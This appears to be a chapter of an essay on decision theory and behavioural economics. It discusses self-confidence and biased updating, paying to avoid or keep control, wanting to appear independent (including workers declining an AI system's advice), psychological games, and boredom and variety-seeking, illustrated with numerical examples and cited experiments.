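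The main analysis covers 656 of the 1,058 students who finished. It leaves out students who ever changed an estimate in the wrong direction or never changed it, though the main results also hold for the full group. On average, students changed their beliefs only 35 per cent as much as Bayes' rule requires, and they responded about 15 per cent more to good news than to bad. The clearest evidence comes from 224 students who heard two good reports and two bad ones. The reports cancel out, so these students should have ended up where they started, but their confidence rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points.

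Mobius and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the students were just bad at probability. Students who scored in the top half on the quiz were as biased as the rest. And when 78 students came back a month later to judge a robot's performance from similar reports, they responded about twice as strongly as they had to news about themselves. The difference between their responses to good and bad news was also smaller for the robot, but with so few students, that could be due to chance. The 2022 version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, which draws on a series of experiments, reports that both biases were substantially weaker when students' egos weren't involved.

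Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and beauty. People stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news, but after bad news their estimates were much less predictable and didn't properly reflect the strength of the evidence. In a neutral control task, the direction of the news made no difference. Mobius and colleagues also found that people treat good and bad news about themselves differently, but their students responded too little to both.

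Other experiments cast doubt on the role of self-image. The economist Alexander Coutts compared how people responded to news about themselves, news that affected their money, and news they had no reason to care about. People revised their beliefs asymmetrically and too cautiously in all three settings, and he found no difference between the neutral news and the news that mattered to them. If neutral news produces the same errors, a wish to feel intelligent can't explain them. Mobius and colleagues also mention a smaller experiment by Zachary Grossman and David Owens, with 78 participants, which found no bias in how people updated their beliefs about their absolute performance.

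There isn't yet a reliable finding that self-image distorts how people interpret evidence. But the dispute over this is mainly about whether people follow Bayes' rule. Someone could follow it perfectly and still want to feel intelligent, as Köszegi's employees do. Someone could also break it without caring what she learned about herself. We can learn more about what people want from whether they choose to see the evidence.

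### Who pays not to know

In the last stage of their experiment, Mobius and colleagues let students bid for information about how they had scored. Each student stated how much she would pay for $2 alone, for $2 and a private email telling her whether she had scored in the top half, and for $2 and the same information sent by email and posted on a web page that every participant could see. She also made bids that included her exact position. Subtracting her bid for the $2 alone from each of the other bids shows how much she valued the information. The result was negative for about 10 per cent of students, meaning they would pay not to find out.

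Less confident students were more likely to refuse the information. Careless bidding could produce some negative values, but it wouldn't obviously explain this pattern. Mobius and colleagues had randomly given students one of nine versions of the quiz, some much harder than others, and students who got a hard version came out less confident. The researchers used these differences to show that lower confidence itself made students more likely to avoid the information, so it doesn't seem that unconfident people just happen to be averse to feedback. Eil and Rao similarly found that people who had received bad news were averse to learning more, whereas bad news in the neutral task had no such effect.

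Because the email was private, the students who refused it probably weren't worried about being seen to do badly. They could still have been protecting their motivation, as Mobius and colleagues recognise. But Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that a student already too discouraged to work should be eager for feedback, since good news might get her started and bad news can't make her do less. Among students confident enough to work, if one prefers not to know, anyone more confident should prefer it too. In the experiments, aversion was more common among the less confident. Motivation therefore doesn't look like the main explanation, although the experiments didn't measure what work the students had ahead of them or how confident they had to be to do it. Offering people their results when they had nothing left to work for would help test this explanation.

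The pattern also fits poorly with Köszegi's model, in which employees seek information when they think badly of themselves and avoid it when they think well. Mobius and colleagues explain the pattern by dropping the assumption that people interpret news correctly. In their model, a person decides in advance how much weight to give good and bad news, balancing the pleasure of a high opinion of herself against the harm from bad decisions. If she has little confidence left, she can preserve it by giving further news little weight, but a definite answer would probably destroy it. Her pleasure rises in a straight line with her belief, which by itself would leave her indifferent to the test, as in the middle row of the table. Her aversion therefore comes from how she weighs the news.

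A curved v(p) could also produce the pattern without any errors in reasoning. Suppose a student finds it especially painful to be certain that she is unintelligent and especially pleasant to be certain that she is intelligent, so v is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. Let v(0) = 0, v(0.3) = 0.38, v(0.7) = 0.62 and v(1) = 1. If she is 30 per cent confident that she is intelligent, she avoids a conclusive test, because her present belief is worth 0.38 and the test has an expected value of 0.3. At 70 per cent she takes it, because its expected value is 0.7 and her present belief is worth 0.62.

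Eliaz and Spiegler's result about the anxious patient limits this explanation. When the student is 70 per cent confident that she is intelligent, she should prefer a gentler test, which either proves she is intelligent or leaves her 30 per cent confident, to the conclusive one. The gentler test is worth 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.38, or about 0.73, and the conclusive test is worth 0.7. If she prefers the conclusive test instead, no v(p) can explain why she avoids it when she is 30 per cent confident.

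## Being independent and being seen as independent

Someone can want to feel intelligent without caring what anyone else thinks. The diner's wish to be independent is harder to pin down, because it could be a wish for any of three things: to make her own choice, to feel that she is making it, or to have her friend believe that she is. Each can happen without the other two, as in these versions of one dinner:

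| What happens | She chooses for herself | She feels that she does | Her friend believes that she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and picks the lamb, but then worries that her friend talked her into it. Her friend thinks so too. | yes | no | no |
| Her friend has secretly asked the waiter to praise the lamb. The praise sways her, but she thinks the lamb was her own idea. | no | yes | no |
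| She texts her brother under the table and orders the lamb because he tells her to. Her friend sees only a confident order. | no | no | yes |

A theorist who gives "independence" a single utility will get some of these dinners wrong. If the diner cares only about her friend's opinion, she should be happy to let her brother choose. If she cares only about choosing for herself, the first dinner gives her what she wants without her knowing it. Choosing for herself is part of how she got the lamb, so it belongs in what Sen called a comprehensive outcome. Her feeling of independence and her friend's belief that she is independent are states of mind.

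### Paying to keep control

The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argued in 2004 that people care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. They called the value of the process "procedural utility" and connected it to psychological needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. If a diner values choosing her own dinner at 2 points, she will prefer a dish worth 9 that she picks herself to a dish worth 10 that someone else picks for her.

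Those two points are hard to measure, because people who keep control of a decision usually also expect it to turn out better. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, dealt with this by first asking people what they expected. Each participant looked briefly at ten quiz questions that she would answer later and ten that a partner would answer, and estimated the chance of a correct answer to each. She then chose ten times between a bet that paid $20 if she got a certain question right and a bet that paid $20 if her partner got a certain question right. She saw only her two estimates, not the questions. Because the prize was the same, anyone who cared only about money would take the bet with the higher estimate, whatever her attitude to risk.

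In the version published in 2014, that rule would have led participants to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of their choices, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. On average they were willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings from the bets. The 2012 version reports a smaller gap, 59.9 per cent against 56.3. It also shows that participants were less willing to keep control when it cost them more in expected earnings. When the percentages for the two bets were within 10 points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent under the money rule. When the percentages were more than 20 points apart, participants almost always took the better bet.

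A utility function can easily represent a preference like this. On one of the 2012 estimates, the average participant would rather bet on herself with a 50 per cent chance of winning than on her partner with a 55 per cent chance, but would switch to her partner if his chance were 57 per cent. Participants differed widely, though. On a stricter estimate, which counts only people who knowingly took a worse bet, 18 of 69 participants did so to bet on themselves, 6 did so to avoid betting on themselves, and the other 45 did neither.

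Participants may have avoided betting on their partners because they knew less about them than about themselves. To check this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how their partner had rated his own chances. Others also learned his score on an earlier quiz and how often previous participants had answered the question correctly. The average premium per person didn't fall. But when the researchers counted choices instead of people, the best-informed group bet on themselves only 0.4 percentage points more often than the money rule implied. Owens and colleagues attribute this to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners. That group had only 26 participants, so it is hard to be sure of this explanation.

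The experiment also doesn't quite measure a wish to make one's own choices, because every participant chose her own bet, whichever one she took. A participant who bet on herself made her winnings depend on her own answer, and she may have liked the idea of earning the money by being clever.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to decide more directly in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In their experiment, one person could keep a decision or hand it to another, and she stated the least effort the other person would have to promise for her to hand it over. At that level of effort, the two options were equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a gamble with known chances and payments. She later put a price on the same two gambles with no decision right attached.

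Suppose a participant is indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over. She then prices the gambles that result from each, without the right to decide, at £10 for keeping it and £12 for handing it over. The right to decide must have been worth £2 to her apart from its results. If she had wanted control only for its results, she would have priced the two gambles equally. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond their instrumental benefits.

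People who pay for control may want to bring about the result themselves, or they may just not want anyone else to. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence for both. In one set of experiments, people were unwilling to use an algorithm that predicted better than they did unless they could slightly influence its prediction. In another, people preferred that others not affect their payoff. Letting a die decide would satisfy only the second preference.

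In all of these experiments, people who had control also knew that they had it, so the results don't separate choosing for oneself from feeling that one does. An experimenter could separate them by asking participants to choose in advance between real control that they will later think was fake and fake control that they will later think was real. A participant who picks the real control wants more than the feeling of choosing for herself.

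### Doing the opposite

Sometimes people want to choose for themselves mainly because someone has tried to stop them. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named this "psychological reactance". When someone threatens a freedom that a person believes she has, she wants to restore it, and the threatened option tends to look more attractive. If the diner's friend tells her that she must have the lamb, she may want the fish instead. A theorist can represent this by giving "lamb, after being told to have it" a lower utility than "lamb". If lamb normally has a utility of 10 for her and fish 7, she will refuse the lamb only if being told to have it lowers its utility by more than 3 points.

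Reactance can be instrumental, since a friend who gets her way tonight may be bossier next week. But a friend who expects reactance can still control what the diner eats, by insisting on the fish when she wants him to have the lamb.

The Underground Man, who narrates Fyodor Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), goes much further. He argues against reformers who think people would behave sensibly if they understood their own interests, and who expect science to work out everyone's choices in advance. He replies that a man will deliberately do something stupid or harmful to prove that he is a man and not a piano key.

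On a broad reading of "outcome", proving that he is free counts as one, so the Underground Man can maximise his utility by choosing a harmful act. Suppose the sensible act gives him 10 points of comfort, the harmful one gives him 4, and proving that he is free is worth another 8. The harmful act then totals 12, so he chooses it, and a reformer who knew about the extra 8 points could have predicted his choice. The Underground Man expects this argument. He says that if someone could calculate even his defiance, he would go mad on purpose to escape the calculation.

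He can prove a prediction wrong only if he hears it. Suppose he gets the 8 points only for doing something other than what a reformer has announced he will do. If the reformer announces the sensible act, the harmful act is worth 12 and the sensible one 10, so he chooses the harmful act. If the reformer announces the harmful act, the sensible one is worth 18, so he chooses that instead. Either announcement will therefore be wrong. An ordinary decision table still describes his choices if we treat the announcement as the state. A second reformer who heard the announcement could predict the agent's choice correctly every time by keeping the prediction in a sealed envelope.

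So the proof can be an outcome if it proves something definite, such as that he doesn't act only for comfort or that he can defy a forecast. He can't prove that no utility function fits him, because anyone fitting a function to his choices would include his defiance among them. This description of him is still testable. If it is right, he will choose comfort when nobody claims to know what he will do, because he then has nothing to defy.

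### What the diner's friend infers

The Underground Man wants to prove something, perhaps only to himself. The diner wants her friend to believe something, so what she should order depends on what her friend will infer. Suppose her favourite dish is worth 10 to her and the other dish 7. Her friend has just ordered the favourite. If the diner orders it too, her friend will think there is a 0.3 chance that she is an independent person. If she orders the other dish, her friend will put the chance at 0.8. Let w be the weight she places on her friend's belief:

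- Ordering her favourite is worth 10 + 0.3w.
- Ordering the other dish is worth 7 + 0.8w.

She switches if 0.5w is greater than 3, that is, if w is greater than 6. If her friend will never find out what she ordered, the friend's belief is the same whichever dish she picks, so her favourite still scores 3 points higher, however large w is.

The friend's estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 can't be just any numbers. If she reasons well and knows how people order, they must match the behaviour of the people she might be looking at. Imagine 100 diners whose friends have just ordered. Sixty are independent and order what they like, which happens to be the friend's dish for 12 of them. The other 40 are followers, and 28 of them copy:

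| Diners | Order the same dish | Order something else |
|---|---|---|
| 60 independent | 12 | 48 |
| 40 followers | 28 | 12 |
| Share who are independent | 12/40 = 0.3 | 48/60 = 0.8 |

Our diner is one of the 12. If she alone switches, the shares barely change. But if all 12 have a w of 8 and reason as she does, they all switch, and only followers still order the same dish. The chance that someone who orders the same dish is independent then falls to 0, and the chance for someone who orders something else rises to 60/72, or about 0.83. A friend who still believed the chances were 0.3 and 0.8 would be wrong.

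The new beliefs also give a diner more reason to switch from her favourite. Switching now improves her image by 0.83 instead of 0.5, so she will switch if w is more than 3.6. If w is between 3.6 and 6, her best order depends on what the others do. Suppose all 12 diners have a w of 5. If the others order their favourites, hers is worth 11.5 and the other dish 11, so she orders her favourite too. If the others switch, her favourite is worth only 10 and the other dish about 11.2, so she switches. All 12 would be slightly better off if they ordered what they liked, but once everyone switches, none of them gains by being the first to switch back.

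Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, define an equilibrium for cases like this. In this equilibrium, nobody would do better by acting differently, given what an observer infers from each act, and the observer makes those inferences by applying Bayes' rule to how people act.

Gradwohl and Smorodinsky consider a woman who wants to hide whether her views are left-wing or right-wing. She can read one of two political blogs. Reading the one that suits her is worth 1, but she loses 1 if an observer learns her politics, so reading it openly is worth 0 if it reveals her views. She would do better to pick a blog by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing and be worth 0.5 on average. But if the observer expects a coin toss, he will learn nothing from her choice, so she would rather read the blog she likes. If she does that regularly, her choice reveals her politics.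 The game has three equilibria. In one she reads the blog that suits her, and in each of the other two she reads the same blog whatever her views.

### Why ordinary games cannot represent this

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass explain in *Language-based Games* (2013) that the outcome of an ordinary game is a record of what each player chose, and utilities depend only on that record. The diner is the only person at her table with a decision left to make, so an ordinary game would give each dish a single utility. But with a w of 5, ordering her favourite is worth 11.5 if independent diners usually order what they like and 10 if they usually switch, even though each person at the table makes the same choice in both cases.

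Ordinary games can represent some concern about what other people believe. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016) gives the example of a student whose teacher asks him a yes-or-no question that he doesn't know the answer to. A correct guess is worth 5 and passing is worth –2. A wrong guess is worth –5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but –15 if she does, because he will be embarrassed. Guessing is therefore worth 0 on average if she doesn't know, so he guesses, and –5 if she does, so he passes.

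This works because the classmate's knowledge is a fact about the world before anyone acts, so the theorist can include it in the states. It doesn't work for beliefs about what a player will do, because the states in an ordinary game don't specify the players' strategies. Bjorndahl and colleagues give the example of a man who wants his marriage proposal to be a surprise. He prefers to propose if his girlfriend doesn't expect it and to wait if she does. If she could always work out what he was going to do, he would have the Underground Man's problem in reverse, because he would do the opposite of whatever she expected. Their expectations and actions can match only if she thinks he is equally likely to propose or wait, and he doesn't mind which he does.

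John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced "psychological games" in 1989 to handle cases like this. In these games, a player's utility depends on what the players believe as well as what they do. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two conditions for an equilibrium. Everyone's beliefs, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs, must match what the players actually do, and no player can do better by changing what she does while those beliefs stay fixed.

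One of the examples from 1989 has a man who must act boldly or timidly in front of his friends. Boldness is risky, but he doesn't want to fall short of what they expect. Suppose acting boldly is worth 1 to him and acting timidly is worth 6 – 10q, where q is the probability his friends give to his being bold. He prefers boldness if q is above 0.5. There are three equilibria:

- His friends are sure that he will be bold. Timidity would be worth –4, so he is bold and gets 1.
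- His friends are sure that he will be timid. Timidity is worth 6, so he is timid.
- His friends think he is equally likely to be bold or timid. Both are worth 1, so he is willing to choose at random.

An ordinary game with one decision-maker has more than one equilibrium only if two of his acts tie for best. In this game, a man with the same tastes might be brave or cowardly depending on what his friends expect, and he is much happier when they expect him to be cowardly.

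The 1989 theory used only the beliefs that players hold before anyone acts, so it could not cover the diner, who cares what her friend thinks once she has ordered. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended the theory so that players update their beliefs during the game. Their 2022 survey includes concern for other people's opinions alongside motives such as guilt and reciprocity.

The diner still maximises expected utility, but a theorist has to work out her utilities and her choice together, as in Caplin and Leahy's model of anticipation. Unlike in that model, her utilities depend on how similar people usually order.

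### Ordering lunch in company

Ariely and Levav begin *Sequential Choice in Group Settings* (2000) with a brunch where one of them was hesitating between pancakes and French toast. He chose the French toast because someone else ordered the pancakes. To find out whether people commonly order differently in company, they collected 814 order slips, covering 2,202 diners, from a Chinese restaurant in North Carolina. The restaurant offered 25 lunches of the same size and price, served as individual portions.

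Each table got a variety score, which was 0 if everyone ordered the same dish and 1 if everyone ordered a different one. A table of three where two people had the same dish scored 0.5. For comparison, a computer randomly moved the 2,202 orders between tables 100 times, keeping the number of people at each table the same, and recalculated the variety each time. This avoided a comparison with people eating alone, who may have different tastes. The real tables had more variety than any of the 100 shuffled sets. Analyzed separately by table size, the difference was statistically significant for every size except three.

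The diner's motive is only one possible reason for ordering a different dish. People may also do so to learn about more of the menu, by tasting one another's food or watching one another's faces. Someone who would hate to watch her friend enjoy a better lunch might instead order the same thing. Ariely and Levav point out that even people who want to make a good impression can end up copying, depending on the impression they want to make. Quester and Steyer (2010), in *Revisiting individual choices in group settings*, examined whether a group's opinion, and how unanimous it is, could explain what people order. So the friend's estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 may not hold at another table. In a group that admires people who fit in, the diner might copy her friend's order to improve her image.

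Ariely and Levav ran two more studies to narrow down the explanations. In the beer study, the extra variety could disappear when group members chose individually. The wine study indicated that people were trying both to gather information and to present themselves as unique. Ariely and Levav conclude that choosing in a group can leave people less satisfied and more regretful, as we would expect if the diner accepts a dish worth 7 instead of 10.

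Ordering individually, though, hides the others' orders from the diner as well as hers from them, so she can't deliberately avoid their dishes. A cleaner test would let her hear her friend's order and then write down her own for a meal that her friend would never see. If she still avoided her friend's dish, she wouldn't be doing it to impress her friend.

### Taking advice from a machine

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelance workers to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and the workers knew that 30 per cent of them would get an offer to do it again for $20, based partly on a human resources specialist's opinion. Almog varied only what the specialist would see. In the private condition, this was each worker's accuracy. In the public condition, it also included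 how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the recommendation.

Workers in the private condition switched to the AI's answer in about 30.5 per cent of cases, and those in the public condition, where switching was visible, did so in 26.2 per cent. Accuracy was 79.1 per cent in the private condition and 76.4 per cent in the public one. Workers in the public condition spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also accepted fewer recommendations without getting better at telling which ones to accept.

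The workers seem to have wanted to look independent in much the same sense as the diner. After the task, they chose whether the public feedback on their profile should emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average, the share choosing confidence in their judgement rose by 117 per cent.

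Because a second job was at stake, the workers may have cared about the specialist's opinion only for the money. But Almog had told them that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task, with help from the same AI. Telling some workers that the specialist had heard about their good record on the platform made no difference. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. These raters did penalise people for using the AI. Accepting three more recommendations counted against a worker slightly more than one wrong answer did.

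We can use that penalty to check whether avoiding the AI helped workers' careers. For every 100 images, workers in the public condition accepted about four fewer recommendations and got nearly three fewer answers right. If the specialist judged them as their fellow workers did, accepting four fewer recommendations would have helped them about as much as getting one and a half more answers right, so they lost more than they gained. They may have expected the specialist to be harsher, or misjudged how much accuracy they were giving up. But they may also have disliked looking dependent on the AI, whether or not it affected their pay.

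Almog tested that possibility in a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), with 50 rounds of a similar task. He designed the treatment to make participants think about how others saw them without affecting their pay or reputation. Participants were paid only for accuracy, but those in the treatment group relied significantly less on the AI and did worse. This is better evidence of a terminal preference than the field experiment's result, because looking independent cost participants money and brought no obvious reward. They could still have been following a habit formed at work, where looking dependent may have consequences.

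### What hiding a choice can reveal

If the diner orders one dish when her friend can see and another when her friend can't, and nothing else has changed, then being seen matters to her. But her switch doesn't reveal w, the weight she puts on her image, because her order depends on w multiplied by the difference she thinks it will make to her friend's belief. If w is 6.5 and the difference is 0.5, her image gains 3.25 points from switching, which is enough to make her give up 3 points of dinner. If w is 20 and the difference is 0.1, her image gains only 2 points, so she orders her favourite even though she cares roughly three times as much about her image. To estimate w, we would also have to ask what she expects her friend to infer.

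For a similar reason, people who act openly may still care what others learn about them. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky show that if the majority don't care about privacy, a minority who do can end up revealing everything about themselves. Given how the majority act, the minority can't hide by acting differently, so they may as well do what they like.

Comparing a person's public and private choices also doesn't show whether she cares what an observer believes about her for its own sake or for its consequences. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky put the observer's belief directly into the utility function and allow both interpretations. In the second, the belief stands in for future dealings that she can't yet foresee, such as working for a boss who dislikes her politics. Her choices in the model are the same under either interpretation.

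Removing the later consequences can help, but a single choice may still mislead us. Suppose the diner's w of 8 consists of 5 for her friend's good opinion in itself and 3 for the favours it will bring. Switching improves her image by 0.5 × 8 = 4 points, more than the 3 points of dinner she loses, so she gives up her favourite. If her friend is about to emigrate and won't be able to do her any favours, switching gains her only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, so she orders her favourite. We might conclude that she only wanted the favours, when she mostly wanted the good opinion for its own sake. We could correct the mistake by offering her a second dish worth 8 instead of 7, because she would then give up 2 points of dinner for 2.5 points of image.

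Finally, changing who can see the choice can't help us detect the wish to choose for oneself or to feel that one does, because both remain when nobody is watching. Suppose the diner avoids her friend's dish even when eating alone at home, because she would feel like a copycat. She orders the dish worth 7 in private and in public. Comparing the two orders would show no effect of being seen, even though she gives up 3 points of dinner both times because of her wish for independence.

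## Avoiding boredom

The viewer's decision to leave the better film, unlike the diner's order, can be explained without mentioning another person. We would say she was bored, but that could mean that she had a restless, unpleasant feeling, that she simply switched to something else, or that she likes her evenings to vary. These can occur separately. A man filling in his tax return can feel bored and carry on, and a tourist can book seven restaurants for seven nights without being bored by any of them.

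### Two films and three evenings

Suppose film A is worth 10 to the viewer and film B is worth 8, but each is worth 3 less if she saw it the evening before. She has three evenings to fill and hasn't seen either film lately.

| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Third evening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| A, A, B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 25 |
| B, A, B | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |
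| A, B, A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 28 |

A theorist who always counts a film at its value when fresh will recommend A every evening and expect a total of 30, but the viewer would get 24. If the outcomes also include what she saw the evening before, the best of the eight possible plans is A, B, A.

On all three evenings she has the same preferences, ranking A fresh (10) first, then B fresh (8), A again (7) and B again (5). On the second evening A fresh isn't available, so she takes the best remaining option, B fresh. A theorist who lists only the films' titles would have to conclude that her preference switched from A to B on the second evening and back to A on the third.

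One evening of history is enough here because her interest recovers in a day, but other tastes may need a longer record. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom*, readers discuss someone who eats strawberries every six months, and one proposes assigning utility to the whole sequence of fruits she eats instead of to each helping.

Even in the film example, it can be a mistake to consider each evening separately. Suppose A is worth 8.5 instead of 7 when the viewer also saw it the evening before. If she picks the better film each evening, she will now see A three times, for a total of 27. But A, B, A is still worth 28. Watching B on the second evening makes A fresh again for the third, so she has an instrumental reason to watch B in addition to enjoying it.

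A liking for variety works differently from a dislike of repetition. Suppose neither film ever gets stale, so A is always worth 10 and B always worth 8, but the viewer gets 3 extra points for having seen both by the end. Seeing A three times is worth 30, and any plan with two showings of A and one of B is worth 28 + 3 = 31, so she doesn't mind which evening she sees B. In the original example she does mind, because A, B, A is worth 28 and A, A, B only 25. Both kinds of viewer switch films, but the order a viewer chooses is evidence of whether she is avoiding repetition or seeking variety.

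### Choosing variety over enjoyment

People can tire of things they like. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes an experiment in which participants heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. They enjoyed it at first, but clearly less after the sixth time. If only enjoyment mattered, people should switch when they would enjoy the alternative more than the next repetition, allowing for any benefit to later plays.

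In several experiments, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched to options they enjoyed less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. The experiments gave no evidence that people switch because a worse option makes the favourite seem better by contrast. Three of the studies supported an explanation based on memory. Looking back, participants rated varied sequences higher than sequences containing only their favourites, although they had enjoyed the varied ones less at the time.

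This resembles the cold-water experiment, in which people chose to repeat the trial that they remembered as less unpleasant. Suppose our viewer tires of A so slowly that it is worth 9.5 when repeated. Three showings of A give her 29 points of enjoyment, and A, B, A gives her 28. If memories count as outcomes and the varied week leaves her with a memory worth more than 1 extra point, she is right to choose it. But she may have chosen it only because she expected to tire of A faster than she does. In that case, she misjudged her own enjoyment, and the better memory is a side effect.

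The size of the sacrifice is also uncertain. Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *A Variety of Effects*, reanalysed the work of Ratner and colleagues and found that variety affected enjoyment more strongly than the original analysis suggested. They don't dispute that people look back more favourably on varied sequences, but suggest that this may come from consuming the items rather than from the setting in which people choose them.

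People can also choose a less pleasant novelty because they see trying it as an achievement. In *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences*, Keinan and Kivetz (2011) consider people who book a freezing room in an ice hotel or order bacon ice cream, even though they expect to find a more ordinary option more pleasant. They attribute these choices to a continual wish to use time productively and accomplish things. Someone who wants to have stayed in an ice hotel needs to do so only once, and may never have been bored with ordinary hotels.

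*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* studied the avoidance of monotony without these complications by removing almost everything else that could make an option attractive. Participants chose repeatedly between two alternatives, neither of which brought reward or punishment. Each choice produced a picture of a neutral object or a recording of a neutral word. One alternative might draw on a small stock of pictures and the other on a large one, so the researchers could vary the monotony and record how much people avoided it. People are unlikely to want to collect such pictures or to expect to remember them fondly. But the task still measures switching, and a participant could prefer the larger stock without finding the smaller one unpleasant.

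### What boredom might be for

Researchers have proposed several functions for boredom itself. In *Same Same but Different*, Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli suggest that it evolved to drive exploration. They think a person gets bored when her rewards no longer differ from what she predicted, leaving her nothing to learn from them. On this account, the viewer gets bored at a second showing of A because she can predict every scene.

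*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) reviews a related theory that boredom arises as a feeling fades and makes people need a different feeling, even a worse one. As evidence, the paper reports that people bored by a stream of pleasant or unpleasant material tended to choose the opposite kind. But novelty doesn't always prevent boredom. A lecture in a foreign language may be entirely new to someone and still bore her, while a regular family meal may not.

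Another account, proposed by Robert Kurzban and colleagues among others, is that boredom signals opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by continuing. If a film gives the viewer 6 points an hour and she could be doing something worth 8, each further hour leaves her 2 points worse off. In an experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, one group sat in an empty room with only their thoughts. Another group sat in a room containing things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, but was told not to touch them. The second group reported more boredom, as this account predicts, since they were giving up something more attractive. Many participants in both rooms broke the rules.

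Danckert and Elpidorou object that fatigue and mental effort can signal the same costs without being boredom. The account also doesn't explain why people who are especially prone to boredom often fail to do anything about it. A third approach attributes boredom to a failure of attention, but cause and effect are hard to separate. In one study, mistakes on a long task predicted later boredom, which in turn predicted later mistakes.

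Their own proposal is that boredom helps to regulate engagement, by which they mean making an effort to get meaning or information out of something in pursuit of a goal. It works in three steps:

1. A person has a range of engagement that she wants or expects from an activity.
2. She monitors how engaged she is.
3. She compares the two, and a mismatch can produce boredom, which prompts her to do something about it.

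Suppose the viewer wants engagement between 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Film A gives her 7 the first time and 3 the second, so she is bored the second time. She can change the film or what she wants from it. If she is tired and wants only something familiar in the background, her range might be 2 to 4, and a film that gives her 3 won't bore her. This also gives another explanation of the Lego result. The puzzle may have made people expect more engagement than they could have, rather than making them aware of a cost.

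The proposal covers more cases than its rivals, partly because it specifies so little. Unless we know beforehand how much engagement someone wants, we can explain any boredom by saying she wanted more than she got. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest changing people's expectations before giving them tasks that vary in how repetitive they are. If the same repetitive task bored people who expected an absorbing one but not people who expected a dull one, that would be evidence for the proposal.

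These theories affect what should go into the viewer's table. If her boredom is only a sign that A now gives her 7 instead of 10, subtracting further points for boredom would count the same loss twice. But boredom can also be unpleasant in itself. Suppose a man is filing a tax return, which is worth 10 to him, and watching a film is worth 8. He should finish the return, even if his boredom is a clear sign that the film would be more engaging. But if the unpleasantness of being bored subtracts 3 points, finishing is worth only 7, and he should watch the film and file another day, unless music would make the work bearable.

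### Electric shocks in an empty room

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) studied how people get on with nothing to do. Students put away their belongings and spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a bare room, with instructions to entertain themselves with their thoughts. When students did this at home, 32 per cent admitted cheating, for example by looking at their phones. In another study, 15 people who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.87 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.20 for 15 who could only think.

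The best-known study added an electric shock. Participants first tried it, rated it and stated whether they would pay to avoid having it again. They then spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts, during which they could press a button to receive the same shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of 18 men and 6 of 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many participants shocked themselves because they found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant.

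On the broad reading of "outcome", these 18 people needn't have contradicted themselves, because a shock during 15 minutes with nothing to do can be a different outcome from a shock at any other time. Perhaps the pain subtracts 2 points of utility and the relief from boredom adds 3. But 3 points for satisfying curiosity would explain the choice equally well, so the choice alone doesn't show that boredom was the motive.

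In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data and found more signs of curiosity than of suffering. When asked why they had pressed the button, 14 of the 18 mentioned some interest in the shock or its effects, and 4 mentioned boredom. Twelve of them reported pleasant thoughts, such as thoughts about friends or beach holidays, and none reported distressing ones. The people who would pay to avoid the shock had rated it only slightly unpleasant, at 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral. Only 17 per cent of participants took more than two shocks, so nearly everyone spent almost the whole 15 minutes thinking. Fox and colleagues add that people can prefer television to thinking without finding thinking unpleasant.

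Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) reply in *Would you fund this movie?* that participants had already felt the shock, so they had little left to be curious about. One had wanted to see whether it would hurt as much the second time, but someone enjoying themselves would be unlikely to wonder about that. Wilson and colleagues also warn that people often invent reasons for what they have done. They note that the enjoyment ratings covered the whole period, including any shocks. If the shocks relieved boredom, those who took them might well end up as content as those who didn't.

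In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), Eder, Maas and colleagues tested the explanations in four experiments with 254 people. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first experiment, participants could press buttons for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Someone who wants only distraction from their thoughts should choose the weakest. Of 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button.

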